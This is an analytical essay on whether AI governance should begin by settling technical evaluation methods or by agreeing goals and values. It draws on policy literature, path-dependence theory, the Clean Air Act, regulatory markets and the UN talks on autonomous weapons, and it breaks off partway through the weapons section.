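# Whether AI governance should first settle technical questions or begin with goals and values

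## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that people use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most people who want it agree that it needs both technical knowledge and a stated purpose, but they disagree about which should come first. On the Technical-first view, researchers must solve the main open problems, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, before anyone sets standards or binding rules, because early rules can make poor choices hard to reverse. On the Goals-first view, societies should agree on aims, values and limits before working out the methods. Its supporters argue that AI develops faster than rules do, and that engineers who work without agreed goals end up settling questions of value that nobody has discussed.

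A parliament that accepts the Technical-first view will fund research and delay its bill, while one that accepts the Goals-first view may pass a law whose central terms nobody yet knows how to test.

### The three layers of a rule

Suppose a law requires developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) to make sure their models are "safe". Nobody can obey or enforce that requirement as written. First, someone has to decide what "safe" covers, for example that a model must not help people make biological weapons. Then someone has to devise an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It might consist of 200 requests for help with steps in making a dangerous pathogen, with specialists judging which of the model's answers would be useful. Finally, someone has to set a pass mark, perhaps no more than two useful answers.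 The rule then has a goal, a method of measurement and a required level.

The goal is a choice of value, because no experiment can show whether a law on AI should protect people from weapons alone or also from fraud, discrimination and loss of work. The method is mostly technical, since research can establish whether the 200 requests cover the real steps and whether different specialists give similar grades. But it also involves values, because somebody decides which harms to test for. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that every tool for scoring AI policies embeds choices of value in what it measures and how it weighs the parts.

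Setting the required level takes a value judgement as well as measurement, although it looks technical because the level is a number. Suppose the developer can adjust a filter. At a loose setting, the model answers two of the 200 dangerous requests and refuses 5 per cent of ordinary questions from biology students. At a strict setting, it answers none of the dangerous requests and refuses 20 per cent of the students' questions. Researchers can measure all four figures, but they cannot work out from them how much obstruction of students is worth accepting for a smaller chance of catastrophe. The level can also be badly wrong if the measurements are unsound. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall that the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s became the basis for an erroneous limit on safe exposure.

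Some of the dispute over which should come first therefore depends on which layer people have in mind. A legislature can forbid help with biological weapons before a good test exists, but writing "two in 200" into law would be rash before anyone knew what the 200 requests measured.

### Four kinds of instrument

The three layers need not be in the same document. A statute, which a legislature passes, may contain only the goal. A technical standard, agreed by a recognised body, sets out how to make, measure or manage something, and often supplies the method. A code of practice gives more detailed guidance on how to meet a duty and is usually issued by or with a public authority. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government has no legal duty to make.

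| Instrument | Force | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binding, with penalties that courts or regulators can impose | The legislature amends it, often over years, though it may let a regulator update some parts |
| Technical standard | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | The standards body revises it by agreement in committee |
| Code of practice | Usually not binding in itself, but a regulator may accept it as a way to show compliance | The issuing body revises it, usually after consultation |
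| Voluntary commitment | Mainly reputation and public pressure | Whoever made it can alter or drop it |

In practice, standards and law overlap. In the European Union, for instance, those who follow a "harmonised" standard are legally presumed to comply with the law.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares how several prominent frameworks adapt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 a "living document" and reviews it regularly, but the framework is voluntary. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was binding and included reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will be hard to amend as a whole, so its drafters allowed certain key provisions to be changed through secondary legislation and left much of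 the detail to outside standards and a code of practice. Kolt and colleagues add that none of these frameworks specifies what information should prompt a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list.

A rule that officials can easily correct is also easy for them to abandon. The European Commission's drafting guidance nonetheless favours less prescriptive measures that avoid locking in specific technical solutions, according to *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's 2024 survey, 29 European AI experts broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical specifics or scope. This suggests that drafting may matter less than lawyers suppose.

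### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, and they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first half of the dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. The philosopher Croy explains Collingridge's example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 designers could have altered the car easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the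 time everyone could see the harms, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

Collingridge thought attempts at better prediction would fail, but he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He advised people to make decisions they can correct. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling write that in practice this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, choosing low fixed costs where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, and continuing to monitor established technologies. For an AI rule, the equivalent might be a law with an expiry date and a test that the regulator can replace without going back to parliament.

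Croy found a weakness in this advice. Correctability costs money, and early in a technology's life nobody can estimate how much is worth spending on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. He answered that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and some ability to predict makes it possible to invest sensibly in correctability.

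Experience since 1980 supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of mostly environmental and safety regulation, finds that control worked well where a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. It also worked in civil aviation and nuclear power, where competent organisations could build precautions into equipment and routines. Control has been harder where the causes of harm are new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI has more in common with these harder cases.

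The pacing problem is the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, attribute it both to exponential improvements in computing power and DNA sequencing and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower. Lawmakers also tend to assume that conditions won't change. The US Congress tied requirements for cleaning up the air to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives a simpler example from maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and so made no provision for ships that steer themselves.

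Writers on AI often cite Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem together, but the two ideas describe different difficulties. Collingridge's dilemma begins with a lack of knowledge, so even a parliament that could legislate overnight would not have known in 1908 what to enact. The pacing problem would remain even if everyone knew what to enact, because institutions might take ten years to enact it. (A more recent, related idea, the evidence dilemma, is the choice between acting on AI risks with weak evidence and waiting for evidence while exposed to harm.) The remedies still overlap. Marchant's list includes expiry dates for laws, compulsory reviews, faster rule-making and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions, and most of these would also make a rule easier to correct.

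### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists, even though a better one exists, because changing it has become difficult. Suppose the legislature writes the 200-request evaluation into its statute as test A, and three years later researchers produce a better one, test B. By then developers have invested in software and secure facilities for running test A. Their staff and outside auditors have trained on it, and suppliers sell tools and services that work only with it. Courts have ruled on what counts as a "useful answer", so lawyers can advise with some confidence on test A but not on test B. Established developers may also like the rule by now, since newcomers must pay setup costs that the established firms have already paid. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence rules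 than the scattered public does.

Each of these steps makes test A more attractive to the next user. Economists call this increasing returns, and the usual model of it comes from Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces a table of Arthur's in which each adopter's payoff depends on how many others have made the same choice. Some of its figures follow, with laboratories as the adopters and the two tests in place of Arthur's unnamed technologies.

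| Laboratories already using the test | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from test A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| Payoff from test B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 22 | 34 |

The first laboratory picks test A because it is worth 10 and test B is worth only 4. For the next laboratory, test A is worth slightly more and test B is still worth 4, so it also picks test A, as does every laboratory after it. Once 100 have chosen, each receives 20, but each would have received 34 if they had all picked test B. Each laboratory chose sensibly, yet none can escape alone, because a laboratory that switches by itself drops from 20 to 4. Between 50 and 60 of them would have to switch together before those switching gained anything. Delay also makes a remedy more expensive. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first laboratory to pick test B, but after 100 adoptions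 it takes more than 16 to persuade one to switch.

Arthur's fuller model has two kinds of adopter, one inclined towards A and the other towards B, who arrive in random order. The technical appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the lead beyond which everyone chooses A. Those who prefer B also choose A once its lead is larger than their preference for B divided by the value each extra adopter adds. If they rate B 6 points higher and each adopter adds half a point, everyone chooses A once its lead exceeds 12. B can win in the same way, and the chance order of early arrivals determines which one does. Arthur warned in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), against assuming that the winner is the better option.

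Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens much in markets. They point out that the adopters in the table have no foresight. If the first laboratory expected 100 others to follow, it would choose test B. An owner of test B could also offer early users a discount and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the famous cases and found them weak. For example, Dvorak himself supervised a navy study that favoured his keyboard over the usual QWERTY layout. They also count a choice as a failure only if people could have avoided the error given what they knew at the time. By that measure, a legislature makes a mistake if it fixes a test in statute when it has good reason to expect a better one within the year, but is only unlucky if it adopts the best test available and research later overtakes it.

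They are less confident about law. Nobody can profit from a better statute as a firm can from a better product, and judges who build on precedent cannot easily make the sudden changes that let markets leave a bad path. Still, legal lock-in is not certain. They cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American states' statutes for limited liability companies, which found that the earliest version of a provision had no particular tendency to become the standard one.

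### Lock-in by a rule and lock-in by the technology

Supporters of the Technical-first view fear that rules will cause lock-in. Carvão and colleagues warn of prescriptive mandates that freeze early assumptions into law, and Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that with new technologies it is often better to wait and see where problems arise. Chesterman's example from early computing is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

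Supporters of the Goals-first view fear that without a rule, the technology will become locked in as firms invest in it, staff train on it, suppliers gather around it, and businesses with a stake in it resist changes. If no law sets an acceptable level of dangerous answers, each developer still chooses a setting for its filter, and customers build products around that choice. Eguiluz and colleagues already see this in automated systems for credit scoring and welfare decisions, which become hard to examine or change once institutions depend on them.

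Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets escape from bad technologies more readily than legal systems escape from bad rules. This supports the Technical-first side less than it might seem to, because the escape they describe needs someone who gains by paying for it. Buyers who dislike a product will pay for a better one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes, however, that the benefits of an innovation tend to go to identifiable people at once, while its harms are typically delayed and spread across the public. Where the people harmed are not the customers, buyers may have no reason to switch.

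## The arguments for each order

### The Technical-first argument

The Technical-first argument begins with the claim, made by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, that decision-makers often know too little to tell where to intervene or which option would work. They also often lack the tools to carry out the policy they choose. One example is watermarking, which places a signal in AI-generated content that people cannot notice but a program can detect. Policymakers in Europe, the United States and the G7 had all taken up the idea, but it was unclear whether existing methods would do what they wanted or keep working as AI improved.

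The next step in the argument is that research can supply what is missing. Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems into a grid. One side lists six things people need to be able to do: assess AI systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, turn goals into concrete requirements, and monitor the wider industry. The other side lists what those tasks apply to, namely data, computing hardware, models and deployed products. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, neither could check on the other until somebody worked out how to verify where chips are and what they are computing, and both problems are in the grid.

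The remaining premise is that early mistakes last. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that "Premature government action could risk ossification" and could place heavy burdens on the wrong targets. They found that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluations yet existed for the dangerous abilities of frontier models. They also feared that clumsy rules would hold back research on reliability and safety, worsening the problem regulators wanted to solve.

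Neither Reuel and colleagues nor Anderljung and colleagues say that researchers should go first, though this seems to follow from their premises. Reuel and colleagues take no position on which policies are desirable, and they state that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Anderljung and colleagues describe a path from practices that developers try out, to national and international standards, and eventually to legal requirements. But they want governments to speed up this process, and they expect that self-regulation will not be enough. The Technical-first conclusion also requires assuming that waiting does less harm than a mistaken rule would, and most of the disagreement between the two sides is about that assumption.

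### OSI and the internet

Supporters of settling technical questions first can cite Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) as a standard that came too early. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) planned OSI as a complete architecture for computer networks. ISO normally standardised established technologies, but some members wanted to write these standards in advance, and many governments backed the project. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) draws on histories of the period and calls the result over-engineered, because its designers had not found out which network functions people wanted or what worked in practice. Meanwhile, the Internet Engineering Task Force, a loosely organised body of engineers whose motto was "rough consensus and running code", judged proposals by their working implementations. Its TCP/IP protocols prevailed over OSI.

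The OSI case is good evidence that premature standards waste effort, but not that they cause lock-in, since OSI lost to TCP/IP despite official backing. The US government required its agencies to buy OSI-compatible equipment from 1990 and dropped the requirement in 1995, by which time TCP/IP had spread almost everywhere.

TCP/IP is the better example of lock-in. Its older version allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers specified a successor in the 1990s, but a large share of internet traffic still runs on the older version. They had developed that version by experiment, much as the Technical-first view recommends, and it became hard to replace because so many people had adopted it.

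Network users avoided OSI because they were free to choose a rival. A statute that required a single AI test would take away that freedom. Mueller and Yoo note that firms must follow any mandatory specification, however outdated, until the regulator updates it. The OSI case therefore counts against writing immature methods into binding law. It gives less reason to delay voluntary standards, although Mueller and Yoo warn that an unproven safety standard may give its adopters only the illusion of safety. The US standards institute, which ranks AI topics by how ready they are for standards, has similar worries.

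### The costs of leaving it to researchers

Researchers also make value choices when they work on methods. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the example of a 2021 ISO technical report that sets out statistical measures for judging whether an AI system is biased. When courts and regulators judge discrimination, they consider statistics, but they also ask about intention and whether, for example, an employer can justify a practice that disadvantages one group. Unlike courts and regulators, the engineers on ISO's committees do not ultimately answer to the public, and most of them work for companies that will adopt the standards. Outsiders also have difficulty getting access to the texts. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share them.

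Mueller and Yoo accept that any benchmark for bias contains a judgement about how much discrimination is tolerable. They reply that people can negotiate such judgements within a well-designed standards body, provided that groups from outside industry have a real voice. Hadfield and Clark think that openness cannot solve the problem, because the body remains private and unaccountable however many people attend its meetings.

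The more people disagree about the goal, the more the order matters. Hadfield and Clark give the example of steam boilers, which used to explode on riverboats. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for them. It did not need a vote on the goal, because people already agreed that boilers should not explode. Testing whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons is much more like the boiler case than testing for bias is, so engineers can reasonably do more of that work before politicians act.

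AI evaluation may also never become a mature science, because the models keep changing. Three years and several generations of models after Anderljung and colleagues complained about missing evaluations, Hadfield and Clark wrote that there were still no operational standards for what makes an AI system unbiased, explainable, robust or subject to human oversight. A defender of waiting can answer that little work has been done. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 Georgetown University estimate that only 2 per cent of AI research concerned safety. That is a reason to spend more on the research, but it weakens the case for waiting for the science to develop on its own, since companies have little reason to pay for tests that no rule requires. Critics of "evidence-based policy" make a similar complaint.

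### The Goals-first argument

The Goals-first argument starts from the premise that a rule is only a means to an end. *Without Shared Values and Goals, Tech Regulations Won't Work*, an essay from the business school INSEAD about attempts to make different countries' technology rules match, puts this bluntly: "To start the process with rules is going about it backwards." The essay argues that a country can copy another's law without its spirit. It also argues that people who believe in a rule's purpose are more likely to comply, while firms that don't share that purpose will obey the rule's wording and defeat its aim. Its example is banking, where regulators wanted stability and bankers kept finding ways to hide risks off their balance sheets.

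Beginning with goals and values requires enough agreement about them. John P. Nelson, in *What Do We Want From AI?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), looks for that agreement in what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values, the goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses even when they disagree about how to reach them. Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens. Over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech, physical safety, equal access to civil rights and several other principles, and over 80 per cent supported privacy, economic opportunity and access to health care. Nelson adds that people's opinions of a new technology may change rapidly as they learn about it, while the values behind those opinions change slowly. If he is right, a law that states a value should go out of date more slowly than one that states a method, an important advantage when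 legislatures are slow.

The argument also depends on when protections are introduced. Nelson notes that societies brought in controls on cars, plastics and pharmaceuticals only after severe harm. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* (2026), argues that engineers cannot add some protections after a system is built. For example, a person refused a welfare payment by an automated system can contest the decision only if engineers made the system explainable and auditable from the start. He therefore proposes that policymakers work out which trade-offs a law is meant to address before legislators draft it, and that engineers find out which legal rights a governance framework has to protect before they build it.

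Marwala and Nelson, too, hold a weaker form of the view that aims should be settled before methods. Marwala says that law, governance and the weighing of trade-offs cannot replace one another. Nelson expects goals to develop through trial and error, and he wants US states to experiment with regulation.

Nelson concedes the most obvious objection, that people agree on values only in broad terms. Everyone favours fairness, but people disagree vehemently about what is fair in hiring or college admissions. He also questions how the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, signed by prominent computer scientists and company heads, would reduce that risk. Large majority support for both free speech and physical safety does not settle which should give way when they conflict, as they may when a biology student asks a model about pathogens. He proposes organised deliberation, in which citizens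 learn about a technology, discuss it and take time to work out their priorities.

Deliberation would probably help, but to choose sensibly between a loose and a strict filter, participants would need to know how many students each obstructs and how many dangerous answers each lets through. This makes Marwala's advice harder to follow than the INSEAD essay's, because governments can agree on a goal without measurements but cannot state many trade-offs without first doing the technical work that was supposed to come afterwards.

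### From principles to practice

A more damaging objection is that principles may change nothing even after people agree on them. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt raised it in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), after dozens of companies, governments and institutes had published similar lists of AI principles, which also resembled those of medical ethics. He argued that such principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping patients, belong to a profession with long-established norms, have proven ways of turning principles into practice, and face legal and professional penalties. AI developers, he said, had much less of all this.

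Later experience partly supports his view. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 management standard for AI, requires a company to adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness, assess the effects of its systems and keep records. As Hadfield and Clark point out, the company chooses its own policy and objectives. It could follow the standard and still have no agreed way to measure whether its model is fair.

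A government can quickly turn principles into numerical tests if it insists. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, set broad aims such as upholding "core socialist values" and preventing discrimination. By 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into tests. Hadfield and Clark report that a developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how this affects the quality and cost of the models. So a government that knows what it wants can get a method and a pass mark within about a year, though not necessarily good ones. A democracy would take longer to settle the aims.

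### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The best-known precedent for setting a goal before anyone can meet it is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 per cent a year later. No carmaker then had equipment that could do this in a mass-produced car. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led work on the bill, argued that Congress should decide what public health required and leave industry to find the means. Lawyers call this approach "technology-forcing".

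Congress's limits on car exhaust worked, but later than planned. Most cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn the pollutants in exhaust into less harmful gases. Because lead ruins the converters, the Environmental Protection Agency also made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. But carmakers won a one-year delay in 1973 after going to court, and Congress granted further delays in 1974 and 1977. The original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and new cars did not have to meet one as strict as the original until the 1990s.

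The delays are evidence that a legislature can correct a number it set too early. Congress changed its number twice, while the goal and the pressure on industry remained. Supporters of the Technical-first view can fairly reply that the corrections required lawsuits and new legislation, and that the carmakers who lobbied for them wanted weaker limits. The same process might not have tightened a limit that was too weak.

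The larger difficulty with the Clean Air Act as a precedent is that an official exhaust test already existed in 1970, because federal limits had applied since the 1968 models. Inspectors could run a car on rollers, collect the exhaust and calculate the grams of pollutant per mile. Mueller and Yoo contrast this with AI, whose risks have many dimensions and are often hard to measure simply. Carmakers knew the required level and how it would be tested, and lacked only the means to comply, whereas an AI developer might face a required level with no agreed test. The Act therefore supports making developers invent safeguards when regulators can already measure the results, for example by the share of known dangerous requests that a model answers. It gives little support to a law that orders a 90 per cent cut in how dangerous models are.

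### Acting now or waiting: an illustration

A small calculation shows what the disagreement about timing depends on. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose a government can enact a compulsory test for dangerous answers now, or wait three years for better research. Without a rule, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $200 million a year. A rule would halve the risk. Each year of waiting therefore costs $100 million, and three years cost $300 million. There is a 60 per cent chance that a rule written now will turn out to be wrong, and replacing it will then cost an amount C. Acting now is cheaper if

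0.6 × C < $300 million,

which means that C must be below $500 million.

Suppose the test appears in guidance that a regulator can reissue, and developers need only change some software. Correction costs $100 million, so the expected cost of error is $60 million and the government should act. Now suppose the danger from AI and the quality of the research are the same, but the test is in the statute, and years of investment and court rulings have made it hard to change. Correction costs $1 billion, so the expected cost of error is $600 million and the government should wait.

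The chance of error makes less difference. If it were 90 per cent instead of 60, the break-even figure would fall from $500 million to $333 million, whereas the way the law is drafted changed the cost of correction tenfold. Some other assumptions also matter:

| Change to the example | Acting now is cheaper if correction costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $500 million |
| A wrong rule prevents no harm at all | $200 million |
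| During the wait, businesses come to depend on the unregulated technology, which adds $200 million to the cost of a later rule | $833 million |
| Three years of research reduce the chance of error only from 60 to 40 per cent | $1.5 billion |

The first calculation favours early action in one respect, because it assumes that even a wrong rule halves the risk until it is replaced. If a wrong rule is useless, acting now has only a 40 per cent chance of bringing the $300 million benefit, so its expected benefit is $120 million and the break-even figure drops to $200 million. The calculation favours waiting in another respect, because it assumes that the later rule is certain to be right. If the later rule still has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, the government compares 0.6 × C with $300 million plus 0.4 × C, and it should act now unless correction costs more than $1.5 billion. The worry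 about waiting for ever is the extreme case, in which research does not reduce the chance of error at all and waiting gains nothing.

No government will know these figures beforehand, as Croy's criticism of Collingridge implies. Not everyone will accept that a 2 per cent chance of a disaster is as bad as a certain loss one-fiftieth the size, especially when lives are at stake. But officials can know that guidance is easier to replace than a statute, and they can choose between the two.

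How much is lost with each year of waiting depends on how fast AI changes society. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. That alone would mean less is lost by waiting, but they do not recommend it. They urge institutional reform and consider the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. Stronger hospital computer networks, for example, would be useful whatever a model turns out to be capable of, so neither side in the dispute over order has a reason to delay them.

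Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. If they are right, a regulator should be wary of writing into law a test made up only of questions that are easy to mark.

### Principles that harden into rules

If it matters so much how hard a policy is to correct, a government may want to act early in a form that it can easily change. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this by changing over time how specific the law is. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to evaluate them by a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and they suit cases in which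 a regulator knows its aim but not which behaviour would best achieve it. Many levels of specificity lie between the two, and the right one may differ from one requirement to the next.

The authors recommend that policymakers start mainly with principles, add rules where practice is ready for them, and have regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers comply. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build up their regulators' capacity. The law should probably include more rules over time. For biological weapons, the law might at first require only that a model not give significant help. Each developer would choose its own evaluation and defend it to the regulator, who could later make the best evaluations compulsory.

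Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice. They think the risks are changing and poorly understood, and that many safety practices are immature. They assume that developers are in the best position to improve those practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules well and are better at judging what companies do. Finally, they assume that frontier developers can live with legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, it might be better to rely more heavily on rules.

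The assumption about legal uncertainty is plausible for a handful of rich companies but would not hold for every business that uses AI. Mueller and Yoo object that vague requirements fall hardest on small firms, which cannot afford specialists to work out what a regulator wants. The assumption about regulators is more doubtful, because judging whether a company's evaluation is good enough takes much of the expertise that officials are assumed to lack. A law made of principles would leave developers largely supervising themselves unless regulators got the extra capacity that Schuett and colleagues ask for.

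### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the goals and private companies to compete over methods of achieving them. (Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a scheme would regulate.) They argue that governments cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough, and that industry standards bodies have no democratic authority to decide what the requirements are for.

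Under their scheme, a government first sets an outcome, either a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. It then licenses several private regulators who can show that their methods achieve it. AI developers must buy the services of one of these regulators, but may choose which and may switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but are not meant to compete on leniency, because a regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence.

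Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government sets a deadline for every developer of frontier models to contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find out how people could misuse them. An expert group licenses these companies. At first it applies a general principle, such as that a company's testing must justify high confidence that attackers could not get significant help from the model. The group decides what "high confidence" means, revises its view as methods improve, and may eventually add specific measurements. The goal is therefore fixed before the science is mature, and better tests can replace worse ones without a new law.

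The paper also argues that this approach would spare countries from having to agree on a common rule. Each country could license whichever regulators met its own aims, and a developer could pick a regulator that several countries had approved.

Licensing still requires officials to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. They can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but a biological attack that has not happened gives them no outcomes to count, so the expert group has to judge the tests instead. Licensing in such cases therefore faces the same shortage of sound evaluations that the Technical-first argument started from.

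Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other weaknesses. A market with only two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators, and frontier AI may be such a market. Regulators who depend on developers for income may also help them cheat. Hadfield and Clark cite two warnings from other industries. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed years of underfunded supervision by the US aviation regulator. Governments would supervise fewer firms, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, but they would have to supervise them properly.

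### Private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo would leave the state a smaller role. They argue that voluntary standards, which industry, academics and civil society groups develop together, are the best of the imperfect options. Because nobody has to adopt a standard, several can compete. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local wireless networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had a longer range and higher speeds. Governments would hold firms to their promises, for instance by penalising false claims to follow a standard, and would act against companies that abused the standard-setting process to harm competitors.

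The comparison with Wi-Fi also shows where the proposal is weakest. Buyers of wireless equipment could tell which kind worked better for them, but a company that adopts a strict test for bias pays for it while most of the benefit goes to other people. Mueller and Yoo concede that such standards may not increase a company's profits, at least in the short term, and rely on other pressures instead. Laws on discrimination and negligence already apply to AI, and a firm that has followed a recognised standard can offer this in court as evidence of reasonable care. Firms also fear public anger and know that a legislature may impose harsher rules if voluntary standards prove too weak.

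A threat of legislation works only if companies believe it and can tell what would provoke it. Legislators must therefore have some idea of the harms they will not tolerate. Even this proposal, which leaves methods to engineers more than the others do, depends on a public decision about goals.

Participation is a further problem, because large companies can employ people who do nothing but standards work. Standards bodies can also reach "consensus" without unanimity. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body in which civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants. If nearly all the others support a proposal and have made a genuine effort to meet the groups' objections, they can adopt it anyway. Requiring separate consensus within each category of participant would protect the minority, but it would also slow the work, and Mueller and Yoo claim speed as one of the main advantages of private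 standards.

In the position paper *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose that the law should define acceptable behaviour and technical standards should specify how to demonstrate it. Their precedent is the EU's data protection regulation, which many organisations put into practice with the help of ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. ISO first published that standard in 2005, more than a decade before the regulation took effect in 2018, so organisations already had a tested method to use. The precedent therefore supports the Goals-first view less clearly than it might seem to. Wasi and colleagues caution that ISO 27001 covers how an organisation runs its security, whereas an AI standard would have to cover how a model behaves. A model that has passed its tests may still behave differently when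 users give it prompts that the testers never tried.

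## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations: definition first or human control first

An autonomous weapon is usually described as one that selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. Diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva have been discussing such weapons since 2013. Some thought states had to agree on a definition before writing any rules. Others wanted states to agree first that people must keep control over the use of force, and then work out which weapons that ruled out.

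### The convention and its rule of consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty. Its bans and limits are in five attached protocols, each covering one type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. States adopted the most recent in 2003. The convention deals only with weapons and the laws of war, and the UN discusses civilian AI elsewhere.

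The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The UN General Assembly can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, as researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out in an essay on the talks.

In November 2013 the parties agreed to put autonomous weapons on their agenda. They held informal meetings in each of the next three years and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles with no legal force. A conference of all the parties in 2021 ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty.

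In 2023 the parties gave the experts a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore draft the contents of an agreement while their governments still disagreed about whether it should be binding.

### Two places to begin

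The case for starting with a definition is that armies and manufacturers need to know what a ban covers. Some warships already carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few governments wanted to outlaw these by accident. At the 2017 meeting, Argentina asked for a precise definition, and Italy said that all the group's other work depended on one, according to *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a daily report by a disarmament campaigner.

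*Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, an analysis by the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), says that disagreement over how to define autonomy took up most of that meeting. It sorts the proposed definitions into three groups, based on the role left to a person, the sophistication of the machine, or the tasks the machine carried out alone. Two hypothetical weapons show how much the choice of definition mattered.

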